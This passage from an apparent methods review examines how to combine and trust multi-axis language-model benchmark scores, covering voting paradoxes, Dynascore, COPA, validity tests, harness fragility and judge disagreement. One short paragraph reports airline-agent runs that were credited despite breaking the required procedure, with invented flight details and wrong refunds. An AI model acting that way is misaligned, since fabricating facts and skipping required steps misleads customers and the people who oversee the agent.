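Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any three of the 22 models formed a cycle on any three of the six metrics, which gives about 30,000 combinations per subject. An evaluator who compares many models on many metrics should therefore expect a cycle somewhere, but a typical comparison of three models may well have none. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles on its benchmark, where Claude beat every other model. It suggests that cycles are more likely with more varied models and tasks.

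### Average ranks and the effect of a new model

An evaluator can avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks across the axes. This always gives a ranking, though possibly with ties. HELM's mean win rate produces the same order if no two models tie on an axis.

The drawback is that a new model can reverse the order of two others. Using their original scores, models A, B and C have average ranks of 2.17, 1.83 and 2.00 (A and B share second and third place on usability), so B wins. Suppose a company releases model T, with 50 for capability, 40 for robustness and 75 for usability. Nobody should want it, because model C is better on every axis. But T comes second on usability, which pushes A and B down one place there:

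| Model | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| B | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| T | | 3.33 |

Model C is now first, although nothing about B or C has changed.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in HELM's results for High School World History. They ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time but didn't change GPT-3.5's place. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

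Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of models in 44 of the 57 subjects. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and a single reversal is enough for a subject to be counted, so this doesn't mean that most pairs are unstable.

Some voting rules produce more stable rankings than others when new systems are added. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed eight rules for benchmarks and tested several on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language tasks. They started with two random systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, this happened an average of 8.0 times per trial under the Borda rule, which awards points by rank. It happened 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of systems it beats minus the number that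 beat it, and never with a plain average of scores.

The rule for combining scores matters as much as the weights. Rofin and colleagues compared five voting rules on SuperGLUE, and three of them produced a different winner than averaging the scores did.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting gives cycles and average ranks give reversals. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer voting rule can avoid every such problem. With at least two axes and three models, no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all five of these conditions:

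| Condition | What it requires of a benchmark | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the axes | A rule meant only for axes that largely agree |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking of all the models, without cycles | Majority voting on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | If every axis ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking | Alphabetical order |
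| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each axis orders X and Y | Average rank |
| Non-dictatorship | No single axis always gets its way | Ranking by accuracy alone |

A workable ranking may still be possible. Universal domain is a very strong demand because it includes combinations of rankings that may never occur, and a benchmark only needs a rule that works on the rankings it actually produces. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics behave in systematic ways. For example, two measures of accuracy will mostly agree.

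The theorem also covers only rules that ignore the size of the differences between scores. An average of fixed scores uses those sizes, and adding model T can't change the average of model B or C. An evaluator who uses an average has to explain how many points on one axis are worth a point on another.

### When majority voting gives a ranking

The best-known pattern that rules out cycles is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one line so that, on every axis, models rank lower the further they are from that axis's top model in either direction. If the models are arranged by size, for instance, the smallest might rank first on speed and one of the larger ones first on accuracy.

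The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, provided the number of axes is odd. To see why, we can order the axes from left to right by where their top-ranked models fall on the line. The middle axis's top-ranked model beats any model to its right, because the middle axis and all the axes before it rank that model higher, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for models to the left. Removing the winner and repeating the process gives second place, and so on.

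Gordienko and colleagues illustrate this with another MMLU subject, Human Aging:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 seconds | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 seconds | 1.000 bytes |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 seconds | 1.013 bytes |

A different model ranks first on each metric, but the rankings are single-peaked in the order of the table. GPT-4-0613, in the middle of the table, ranks first overall because it beats each of the other models on two metrics. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes second because it is faster than GPT-4-1106-Preview and gives shorter answers.

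With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if one model is never last, since that model can go in the middle. In the Formal Logic cycle, every model is last on one metric. If model A's usability is 71, model B is likewise last on usability. If A's usability were 69, B would not be last on any metric and would beat both other models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often these patterns occur, using 83 sets of three to nine models on all 57 subjects. They drew their metrics from four versions of accuracy and two measures of efficiency (time and length). These are the results for three metrics at a time:

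| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority voting gives a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are less encouraging than they look, because the accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow and so nearly always agree. Two of them can outvote the efficiency metric almost every time, which makes the combined ranking close to a ranking by accuracy alone. Capability, robustness and usability are meant to measure different things, so the last row is the better guide for them.

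The last row also shows that single-peaked rankings are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to be consistent. Majority voting was consistent about twice as often as the rankings were single-peaked.

Comparisons of only a few models are often consistent by chance. Three random rankings of three models avoid a cycle 94.4% of the time, and HELM's rankings did so in 98.3% of cases. With nine models, HELM's rankings avoided a cycle in 80.0% of cases, against 14.2% for random rankings, so real metrics clearly have some structure that helps prevent cycles.

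### A shortlist when there is no ranking

A buyer often needs only a winner, and a winner can exist when a full ranking doesn't. Gordienko and colleagues recommend first testing whether the rankings have one of the patterns that guarantee consistency. If they don't, an evaluator should:

1. Compare every pair of models by majority voting. If the results form a consistent ranking, publish it.
2. If they don't, check whether one model beats every other, and name it as the winner if so.
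3. If no model does, find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Publish this group as a shortlist, along with the conflicting results inside it.

A buyer can then choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues tried the procedure on three benchmarks, two of which compare older kinds of classifier:

| Benchmark | Metrics | Cases | Full ranking | One model beats every other |
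|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, length | 4,731 | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two robustness metrics | 63 | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 80 | 50% | 76% |

The last column includes the cases with a full ranking. On OpenML, 19 datasets had no overall winner, and the third step shortened the list for 18 of them.

The procedure also works on the ten current models in *AgentPerturb*. Here the three voters are the capability index, the relative loss on APEX-Agents and the relative loss on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 5 beats each of the other nine models on at least two of them. GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come next, in that order.

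The remaining six models have no consistent order. For example, Qwen3.8-Max beats GLM-5.2 on capability and Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 beats GLM-5.1 on capability and APEX-Agents, and GLM-5.1 beats Qwen3.8-Max on both robustness scores. The results would be enough for a buyer to choose one model, but not to rank all ten.

That answer is fragile, though. Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6-Sol by two points on the capability index and by one percentage point of relative loss on Toolathlon. The Toolathlon gap is too small to establish with 25 tasks. Robustness also has two of the three votes here, and an evaluator could just as reasonably give capability an extra vote. Gordienko and colleagues measured this kind of fragility on HELM by resampling the test questions. In cases where the original results gave a full ranking, the same model still won in 87.1% of the samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed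 the same in only 75.6%.

Another option is to leave some pairs unranked, as the Pareto frontier does. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) did this in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* with three algorithms for training neural networks, judged by performance and speed on eight problems. For each problem, they ordered two algorithms only if one dominated the other. They then looked for the most typical of the eight partial rankings and the most unusual, which came from a problem that used an older type of network. This method helps benchmark designers find problems that stand out, but a buyer still has to choose between algorithms it leaves unranked.

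### Exchange rates between axes

Voting ignores the difference between a small lead and a large one. The alternative is to convert all the axes into a common unit. Dynaboard, a platform for testing language models (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), did this with an idea from economics. It combined performance (such as accuracy), robustness, fairness, speed and memory saved into a Dynascore.

The method estimates how much of each quality developers give up for one more point of performance. It sorts the models by performance and compares each with the next one down:

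exchange rate for metric M = average of |difference in M| / |difference in performance|

If the rate for memory is 0.5 gigabytes per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points of performance. The Dynascore converts every metric in this way and takes a weighted average:

Dynascore = sum of (weight × M / exchange rate for M)

By default, performance has half the weight and the other four metrics share the rest equally. Users can change the weights, and the ranking updates immediately. Doubling the weight on memory in effect means accepting only half as much extra memory use for each point of performance gained.

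The exchange rates depend on two bold assumptions. They treat developers' past trade-offs as a guide to what users want, and they assume a trade-off where there may be none. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best model (DeBERTa) led the next (RoBERTa) by 0.47 points in performance and 0.88 in robustness. Choosing DeBERTa sacrifices neither, but the formula still gives a rate of 1.9 points of robustness per point of performance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are only a starting point for users to adjust.

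A weak model can also change the rates greatly. The published scores for that task give an exchange rate for robustness of about 6.5. Most of this is due to FastText, the worst of the seven models, which scored 1.12 points below the next model in performance and 30.86 points below it in robustness. Without FastText the rate would be about 2.3, so a point of robustness would count nearly three times as much. Removing FastText would not have changed the order of the other six models here, but removing a weak model could do so in other cases. Ma and colleagues warn that a Dynascore is meaningful only alongside the other models on the same leaderboard.

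The same weights can therefore have very different effects on different tasks. Performance always has half the weight, but the other four metrics contributed about 10% of DeBERTa's Dynascore on the sentence task and 47% on the review sentiment task.

The sentiment results also show why performance needs a large weight. One baseline gave the same answer to every question, so changes in wording never affected its answers and it scored 100 for robustness. FastText beat it on performance by 53.3 to 35.9, but the baseline had the higher Dynascore, 57.9 against 57.4. Requiring a minimum performance score would have excluded the baseline without changing the exchange rates.

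Even users who set their own weights have to assume a constant trade-off between axes. In a weighted sum, the first gigabyte saved counts as much as the tenth, although only one of them may determine whether the model fits on a phone.

### Rescaling by rank

Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025), in *COPA*, rescale each axis by rank instead. They replace a model's score with u, the share of models that do better on that axis, so the best model gets 0 and a middling one about 0.5. The winner is the model with the smallest value of

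((w₁u₁)^p + (w₂u₂)^p + …)^(1/p)

where each w is a weight and p is at least 1. With p = 1 this is a weighted average of ranks. A larger p puts more emphasis on a model's worst weighted rank, and when p is infinite only that rank counts. The weights have a simple meaning. If performance has a weight of 0.75 and carbon emissions have 0.25, being in the top 25% for performance is worth the same as being in the top 75% for emissions.

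Javaloy and colleagues tested this on 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of these, 487 were on the Pareto frontier for six benchmarks and emissions, far too many to inspect by hand. Four methods, each told to treat average performance and emissions as equally important, chose models built on four different base models:

| Method | Base model | Average score | Place on performance | Emissions | Place on emissions |
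|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | Top 0.9% | 3.53 kg | Top 86.8% |
| Dividing by the maximum | GPT-2 | 6.0 | Top 90.9% | 0.04 kg | Top 0.05% |
| AHP, an older decision method | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | Top 7.2% | 0.62 kg | Top 20.9% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | Top 17.3% | 0.60 kg | Top 18.2% |

The models are old, so the table is useful only for showing how the methods behave. The first two methods show that "equal importance" means little until someone has chosen a scale. Emissions barely affected the plain sum, and performance had little effect on the ranking after dividing by the maximum.

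COPA selected the most balanced model by rank, as Javaloy and colleagues intended. Many buyers would still prefer the model AHP selected, which scored 5.6 points higher and emitted only about 0.02 kg more. Because many models have similar emissions, that small difference lowered its ranking by almost three percentage points. COPA treats a rise of ten percentage points in rank as equally valuable anywhere on any axis, however small the real difference.

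Other kinds of rescaling can distort a comparison even more. Javaloy and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 14 methods for training one model on five tasks. Ranking the methods by average percentage improvement over a reference gave the same order as ranking them by one task alone, because the reference had almost no error on that task and tiny changes in error became huge percentages.

Rescaling by rank also needs many models. If we treat the models as a sample from a wider population, the standard error of a mid-ranked model's percentile is about 1 percentage point with 2,148 models but about 16 with ten. With p = 1 and only a few models, COPA has the same weakness as any average of ranks, which is that adding a model like T can change the winner.

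The user still has to choose the weights and p, which Javaloy and colleagues accept as unavoidable.

### Disagreement makes rankings less stable

An overall ranking is easiest to defend when the axes agree, but then the extra axes add little. Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this tension in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, with tasks as the axes. They defined diversity as how much the tasks' rankings disagree, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random rankings. They defined sensitivity as the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking without changing how the models compare on any single task.

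For seven benchmarks that average scores, researchers simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order. In an average, this is equivalent to lowering the task's weight, so the experiment shows how far reweighting can change a ranking. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones.

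More diverse benchmarks had more sensitive rankings. The correlation between diversity and the change in the ranking was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst reweighting reversed 12% of model pairs. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst reweighting reversed 54% of pairs.

An algorithm searched for these worst cases, and it could cut some tasks to as little as a hundredth of their original influence, which no sensible evaluator would do. Even when every task kept at least a tenth of its influence, the model that moved furthest on each real benchmark moved by between 18% and 71% of the length of the table.

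One advantage of averaging ranks is that the result is hard to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to include in a model's training data for that model to come first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under majority voting. A leading model already beats nearly all the others on most tasks, so a challenger must come first on almost every task to exceed its win rate. Under majority voting, the challenger has to beat each rival on only about half the tasks.

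An evaluator who worries about developers training on the test may prefer win rates, even though adding a weak model can reverse the order of two better ones. Fixing the set of models before computing the win rates would prevent those reversals, but it would leave out new releases until the next edition.

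## Are robustness and usability measured well enough to compare models?

Every ranking and chart so far depends on the scores for each axis being reliable. A sceptic can object that robustness and usability scores are too noisy, and depend too much on how evaluators produce them, to be worth comparing. On this view, reporting a profile adds error rather than information, and a buyer would do better with one well-measured capability score.

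Running more tests reduces random error, but it doesn't help if a test measures something other than what its name suggests, a problem psychologists have a standard way to check for.

### The multitrait-multimethod test

Suppose a psychologist measures shyness and anxiety, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. The two shyness scores should correlate more strongly than the scores from the shyness and anxiety questionnaires. If the questionnaire scores correlate more strongly, they mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this comparison in 1959 and called the table of all the correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix, where a trait is the quality being measured and a method is a way of measuring it.

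*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) describes the matrix as a check on ergonomic assessments and lists the criteria. Repeating the same measurement should give the highest correlations in the table. Measures of one trait by different methods should give the next highest. Correlations between different traits should be lower, even when the traits are measured by the same method.

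Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the test to language models, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined what predicts whether two benchmarks rank the models similarly. A shared score format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a language model) was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared purpose, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, grading by a language model and everything else, a shared purpose no longer predicted agreement.

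They also found benchmarks that seem to measure the wrong quality. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

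Over-refusal, one of the usability measures, did much better. The model ranking on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, agreed far more with rankings on other over-refusal benchmarks than with those on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so refusal and over-refusal may reflect the same tendency. Either way, a capability score is a poor substitute for measuring over-refusal directly.

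An over-refusal score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that identifying refusals by searching for typical phrases, instead of using a judge model, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Researchers have checked other usability measures even less. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, how often simulated patients succeeded at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how often human participants did.

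### Two robustness scores for the same ten models

*AgentPerturb* measured ten models' capability and robustness on two benchmarks, which allows a small version of the test. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the scores Xu and colleagues published. Robustness here is the share of its clean score that a model kept.

| Scores compared | Same quality | Same benchmark | Rank correlation |
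|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores on both benchmarks | Yes | No | 0.42 |
| Robustness on both benchmarks | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| Clean score and robustness, APEX-Agents | No | Yes | −0.13 |
| Clean score and robustness, Toolathlon | No | Yes | 0.77 |
| Clean score on APEX-Agents, robustness on Toolathlon | No | No | 0.38 |
| Clean score on Toolathlon, robustness on APEX-Agents | No | No | 0.59 |

Robustness fails the test. Its two measures barely agree, and a model's clean score on Toolathlon predicted its robustness on APEX-Agents better than its robustness on Toolathlon did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, was the least robust of the ten models on APEX-Agents but the fourth most robust on Toolathlon. Capability also fails, because the correlation between its two measures (0.42) is lower than two of the correlations between different qualities.

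One explanation is that "robustness" is several qualities, each specific to an environment. This would fit the earlier finding that altered procedures hurt performance most on APEX-Agents, while missing user information hurt it most on Toolathlon.

The other explanation is noise. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Random error also pulls correlations towards zero. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of two scores, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself, then the highest correlation we can expect between them is

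√(r₁ × r₂)

If both robustness scores had a reliability of 0.3, their expected correlation would be only 0.3 even if they measured exactly the same quality.

Each model attempted each clean task only once, so the actual reliabilities are unknown, but they could easily be that low. If a model had an independent one-in-four chance of solving each of Toolathlon's 25 tasks, its clean score would have a standard error of 8.7 points. For a typical model, that error alone would move the share kept by about 24 percentage points, which is more than the 14-point standard deviation of the ten models' actual shares. The 24 points are an upper limit, because real models solve some tasks nearly every time and others never.

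The perturbed scores are based on 300 runs per model instead of 25, and they agree much better across the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Some of that agreement comes from capability, but the agreement is still one more reason to publish perturbed scores alongside any ratio.

The benchmarks also differ in ways that have little to do with robustness. APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon gives none, so a mistake that loses a few points on APEX-Agents might fail the whole task on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues also used only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which all the runs finished within their computing budget, and these may not be typical of the rest.

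We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Either way, a buyer shouldn't expect a robustness score from one environment to hold in another. Xu and colleagues recommend measuring robustness directly in the environment where the model will work.

### Robustness axes that are repeatable but different

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) had enough data to separate real differences from noise, although it tested another kind of model. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine, for instance, can find texts with similar meanings. Frank and Afli tested 16 of them on 32 datasets. They used a language model to rewrite the texts in eight ways, grouped into three axes (style, length and language), and repeated everything three times.

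To check repeatability, they split the datasets into random halves and compared the models' robustness rankings on each half. The median correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the axis and on whether the datasets were English or multilingual. Robustness rankings can therefore be quite reliable when an evaluator uses many datasets and repeats the runs.

The same model could still do well on one of the three axes and badly on another. On the English datasets, changes of length hurt every model except Llama-Nemotron-8B, which lost almost nothing. But that model lost 12.6 points when the texts were translated into different random languages. Frank and Afli call the axes "partly decoupled". Some of the loss from translation reflects missing capability rather than fragility, because several of the models know only English. Frank and Afli advise leaving out the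 language axis for a service that handles only English.

Studies of language models also disagree about how general robustness is. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words in three benchmarks and tested 23 models. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two (−0.47 and −0.67). *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found no consistent ranking of model families by robustness. By contrast, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of change, such as replacing spaces with tabs, act as largely equivalent noise.

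These results are compatible if the environment matters more than the kind of change, at least for small changes to a prompt. An evaluator could then measure the effects of typos and stray tabs on one axis but would need separate axes for customer service and financial modelling.

### Twenty-six versions of one multiple-choice test

Sometimes a score changes mainly because the test is fragile. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 downloadable models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations that varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. In the standard configuration, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly on average. The table shows how many answers stayed correct in every version.

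| What varied | Versions | Correct in every version, as a share of all questions | As a share of the answers originally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 6 | 0.60 | about 80% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 0.40 | about 53% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 0.31 | about 42% |
| All three | 26 | 0.11 | about 15% |

The strict rule partly explains the last row. An answer with an independent 95% chance of being correct in each version would be correct in all 26 only 26% of the time. But the rule can't explain why the scoring method lowered scores the most, since the scoring method had the fewest versions.

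The option-order result mostly reflects the models. A model that can answer a question should do so whatever the order of the options, and many of the correct answers lost when the options were reordered were probably lucky guesses.

Much of the prompt-format effect probably comes from the harness. In the two simplest formats, Gemma4-31b always scored above 81% and came first when the options were labelled with letters. When they were labelled with digits, it scored below 63% and Qwen3-14b came first, regardless of the order of the options. Numbering the options is unlikely to reduce Gemma4-31b's knowledge. The harness allowed only eight tokens for an answer and marked it wrong if those tokens contained no valid label, so a model that began with a polite preamble could fail without choosing a wrong option. Parupudi released counts of these unreadable answers but has not yet separated them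 from wrong ones.

For the scoring method, the harness is an even more likely cause. The standard method shows the model all four options and reads its choice. The two alternatives show only the question, calculate the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation, and pick the most probable. The model can't compare the options, and a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without them. Under the definition of a perturbation used here, switching to either alternative arguably changes the task.

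So the 0.11 is a poor estimate of how fragile the models are. It is better evidence that a score means little without a description of the harness, and this applies to capability too. Compared with the standard ranking, the average alternative configuration reversed about 29% of the pairs of models. A sceptic who rejects robustness scores because they depend on the evaluator's choices would have to reject many capability scores for the same reason. (Parupudi's models have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier.)

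### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues, who left the 24 faulty airline tasks out of *τ-bench*, also compared results with and without them. Removing the tasks clearly raised accuracy. Among the reliability measures, calibration improved the most. A wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it is rightly confident in a correct solution. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

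This follows from their formulas. If the harness marks every attempt at a faulty task as wrong, the outcome never varies, so the task gets a perfect consistency score, and removing it can lower the agent's average consistency. Removing it doesn't change the robustness ratio. For example, if an agent scores 80% on 26 sound tasks and 60% after perturbation, adding 24 tasks that nobody can pass lowers these scores to 41.6% and 31.2%, but the ratio is still 0.75. The difference between the scores falls from 20 points to 10.4.

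Unlike a difference, a ratio therefore has some protection against bad answer keys. This protection is incomplete because a model may pass an ambiguous task on one run and fail it on the next. If 24 tasks are useless, the evaluator also has only about half as much data as the benchmark's size suggests.

Harnesses also make errors in the agent's favour. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 131 airline runs, from three models, that received credit even though a judge model found that the agent had broken the required procedure. Many of the runs involved real faults, such as wrong refund amounts and invented flight details, but a few exposed flaws in the benchmark.

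### Judges that disagree

Many usability measures need a judge model, because helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran the same judge ten times on 200 answers per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but models next to each other in the ranking often differed by no more than that. *MÖVE* recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

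Different judges often disagree. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models from different companies reviewed 150 recorded runs and judged whether each failure was the fault of the agent, the automatic checker or the task. They disagreed on 74 of the 150. People then settled those cases without seeing the models' labels. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), which agent ranked first depended on whether the labels came from experts, an automatic checker or a judge model.

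Averaging the scores of several judges helps with rankings. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts on 13 qualities. Their average scores had a mean reliability of 0.84 for ranking the texts, but gave reliable absolute levels for fewer than half of the qualities. This makes it harder to set a minimum acceptable score, which depends on the absolute level.

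### Ceilings and training to the test

A test can't rank models if nearly all of them get close to full marks. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks for this reason. Rabanser and colleagues' tests of tool faults and changed data formats have the same problem. They also cap the ratio at 1, which adds a small bias. If a perturbation has no effect on a model, chance will still push its ratio sometimes above 1 and sometimes below. The cap lowers the high ratios to 1 but leaves the low ones unchanged, so with a standard error of 0.10 the model's expected score is 0.96 instead of 1. Of two equally robust models, the one with the noisier score will therefore tend to score lower.

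Once a set of perturbations is public, developers can also train on it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. Training on perturbations can make a model more robust if it learns to check tool descriptions against what the tools actually do, but memorizing twelve kinds of edit would mostly improve its test score. *AgentPerturb*'s data suggest that training on one kind of perturbation might not help with others, because weakness to one only moderately predicted weakness to another.

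Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variations for each evaluation, for example by renaming data fields or changing the rate of faults. HTEB already generates new rewrites of its texts. But Frank and Afli note that models trained on text written by language models may get inflated robustness scores because such rewrites resemble their training data. In *AgentPerturb*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose which part of each task to alter and how, and was also one of the models tested. Its score fell by only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, but its middling result on Toolathlon doesn't suggest an unfair advantage. Keeping one entire category of perturbation secret and using more than one model to write the rest would make both problems easier to detect.

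### An average inherits the errors

Combining noisy axes into one score reduces random error. If three axes have independent random errors of equal size, the error in their average is 42% smaller than the error in each axis. But averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently push scores in one direction, such as a judge's preference for one developer's style, and it makes those errors harder to find.

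Gringras tested this for safety benchmarks, with six models and about 60,000 scored answers. The reliability of a composite of four benchmarks was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means it separates the models perfectly. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88, so the composite could separate the models well or hardly at all. Gringras concludes that nobody should base the decision to release a model on such a number.

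In the same data, an average across models can hide large changes in individual models' scores. One test measured whether models avoid telling users what they want to hear. Gringras ran it directly and then through software that splits a question among several calls to the model. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, an average gain of one point.

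Publishing uncertain robustness and usability scores with error bars is better than leaving them out, since readers can ignore a score they distrust. Reporting capability alone until the other measurements improve amounts to treating all models as equally robust, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point fall on APEX-Agents is too large to fit that assumption.

### Repeated measurements that would settle the dispute

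To find out whether robustness is noise, one quality or several, an evaluator would have to repeat each test and run it in more than one environment. The comparison has three likely outcomes:

| Repeats of the same test | Different environments | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | The scores are too noisy to compare models |
| Agree | Disagree | Each environment needs its own robustness axis |
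| Agree | Agree | One robustness axis is enough |

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a related grid, with qualities as rows and ways of altering the input as columns. Repeated runs are essential because an evaluator who runs everything once can't calculate how much of the variation is noise, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out. That paper's design uses three runs.

Many more repeats may be poor value, however. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores on a coding benchmark comes from stable differences between tasks. This share, ρ, was between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. If the evaluator wants to generalize to new tasks, R runs per task change the error variance to

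ρ + (1 − ρ)/R

times its value with one run. Even unlimited repeats would therefore reduce the standard error by at most 23% when ρ is 0.59 and by 3% when it is 0.95. After a few runs, the money is better spent on new tasks. The same applies to judges: if one judge consistently favours one model, only other judges or people can correct for it.

*AgentPerturb* could provide a first answer with fairly little computation. Splitting its 25 tasks per benchmark into random halves, as Frank and Afli did with their datasets, would give a rough estimate of reliability without any new runs. Running the clean tasks four more times would take 2,000 runs for all ten models, compared with 6,500 in the original experiment, and would reduce the noise in the clean-task results, where it is probably worst.

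The answer would hold only for the systems tested. Pan and colleagues note that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model, its data or its tools change, so an evaluator would need to repeat at least the affected tests after each update.
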